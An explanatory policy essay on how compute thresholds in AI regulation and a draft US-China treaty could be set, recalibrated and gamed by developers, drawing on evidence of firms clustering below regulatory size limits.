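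The Commission's power to designate models makes it less useful to stop just short of the threshold. Under a fixed rule, a developer could escape every obligation by cutting a run about 2%, from 1.01 × 10²⁵ to 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If there is a 60% chance that the Commission will designate the model anyway, the expected benefit of that cut falls by 60%. The Commission can also change the threshold and add new benchmarks through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation, as algorithms and hardware improve.

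The same discretion would be harder to use between rival states. The Commission is a single authority whose decisions companies can challenge in court. If an international body with similar powers designated one country's leading model at another's request, the first country would suspect a commercial motive whether or not there was one. Without those powers, the body could not respond to a dangerous model that stayed just under the threshold.

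The draft agreement on superintelligence tries to let its technical body act quickly without giving it much independent power. The body's director can change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless an executive council approves it. The council starts with only the United States and China as members, and each has a veto. An emergency reduction could therefore interrupt a four-month training run for one month, after which the government that wanted the run to continue could restore the old threshold by vetoing the reduction. Requiring both governments to agree before loosening a tightened threshold would prevent this, but it would also let either one keep a mistaken threshold in place indefinitely.

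Either country's inspectors can also refuse to approve an individual run between the two thresholds. This lets them stop a run that meets the numerical rules but looks dangerous. It also allows retaliation, since a government whose run was blocked can block the other side's next one. Requiring written grounds for refusal and setting a deadline for a technical review would make retaliation harder. Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* generally thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, which suggests giving independent specialists a role in the review.

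MIRI's researchers prefer numerical caps because they prevent some arguments over interpretation. Their precedent is the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But countries can still dispute measurements when the limit is a clear number. In the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, based on uncertain seismic estimates. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two countries had agreed on better verification.

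### Recalibrating a line with test results

A treaty can reduce the need for discretion by stating in advance how a line will move. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes adjusting the compute threshold when a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less computation than any earlier model. It leaves the formula open, but a simple version would be:

new line = old line × (least compute that now reaches the level ÷ least compute that reached it before)

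If the earlier record was 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a new model needs only 10²⁴ FLOP, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP falls to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The paper adds that evaluations are imprecise enough to require a substantial safety margin.

Adjusting the threshold depends on information from the developer with the most to lose. A company that discovers a more efficient method can use it to build a stronger model while staying under the existing threshold, and reporting the method would lower the threshold for every developer, including that company. To hide the gain, it could overstate the computation it used or make the model do worse on the tests. Faking efficiency to restrict a rival would be harder, because the company would have to produce a capable model and a training record that held up when parts of the training were rerun.

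A monitored tier lets inspectors gather their own evidence. Under the draft agreement, they would see the code and data for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and could test the resulting models. If models trained with 10²³ FLOP became steadily more capable, the technical body could lower the halt threshold without waiting for a developer to announce a breakthrough. These tests would not detect methods that developers used only in hidden data centers.

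### Lines tied to the largest run

A relative line moves with the frontier, for example by covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This keeps the number of covered models manageable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10²⁶. It forecast the following totals for the end of 2028:

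| Fixed line | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 models | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 models | 45–148 |

The relative line would instead cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The forecast extends trends from 2017 to 2023, before developers relied heavily on reasoning training, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain, though the contrast between the two kinds of line is probably more reliable. An inspectorate with a fixed staff could plan for about 15 large models a year much more easily than for a caseload that keeps growing.

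However, a relative threshold moves in the wrong direction for a halt line, because it rises as training compute grows. Heim and Koessler report that training compute has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, the line would be 64 times higher after three years. If better algorithms also made each operation three times as productive every year, developers could use about 1,700 times as much effective compute without crossing it. A relative threshold makes more sense for reporting, with a separate halt line that does not rise automatically.

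Even when a moving threshold only triggers reporting, one false declaration can raise it for every developer. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the compute used in the largest run. If that run used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. If its developer reports 10²⁷ instead, the threshold rises to 10²⁶, and runs between 2 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP no longer have to be reported. The developer could inflate the total by adding experiments, repeated calculations or idle chip time to the declared run, and may also welcome the publicity. Inspectors who mainly look for hidden training may miss this because they expect developers to report too little.

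The number of chips a company has registered limits the size of the run it can credibly claim. At 35% utilization, a four-month run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 56,000 H100s, and one of 10²⁷ needs 280,000. A company with only 60,000 registered chips could not credibly claim the larger run, but one with a million could. The treaty could therefore let only verified runs raise the threshold. It could also set the threshold at a tenth of the fifth-largest run instead of the largest. One exaggerated report could then raise it no higher than a tenth of what had been the fourth-largest run.

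### Clustering just below a line

When a rule applies only above a certain size, an unusual number of cases may collect just below that size, which economists call bunching. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found it among Spanish firms near €6 million in revenue, above which a special tax unit monitors firms more closely. The bunching was stronger in industries whose transactions leave more of a paper trail, where closer monitoring would reveal more.

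This matters for tiered treaties because crossing the Spanish threshold brought only closer monitoring, the same mild consequence that a treaty's lower tier is supposed to have. Developers may therefore put real effort into avoiding inspectors even when nobody is asking them to stop training.

Firm-size rules have a similar effect. In France, many labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees, and the number of firms drops sharply at that size. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimated that the rules cost affected firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. This fairly modest burden was enough to change firms' size, or at least the size they reported. A halt would impose a much greater burden on an AI developer.

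Nobody seems to have published a comparable test for AI models. Cohere, an AI developer with its own interest in the rules, warns in *The Limits of Thresholds* that compute thresholds could encourage gaming, but it doesn't measure whether they do. Some well-known models fall below the EU's threshold, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Limited chips or a wish for models that are cheap to run could explain those totals as well as gaming could.

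Too few models also exist for a convincing test. Suppose that without a rule, ten models would fall just below the threshold and ten just above it. If three developers shrink their runs to avoid the rule, the split becomes 13 to 7. Chance alone would put at least 13 of 20 models below the threshold about 13% of the time. Outside estimates of training compute are also uncertain enough to put some models on the wrong side.

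A monitored tier would supply better data, because inspectors would have a declared total for every run above the lower line and could look for a cluster just below the halt line. Some developers in that cluster would simply be complying, since stopping at 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP is legal under a limit of 10²⁴, but inspectors would have a reason to examine those runs first. They could also repeat a larger share of runs with higher declared totals, so that a developer would gain little by reporting a total slightly below any particular number.
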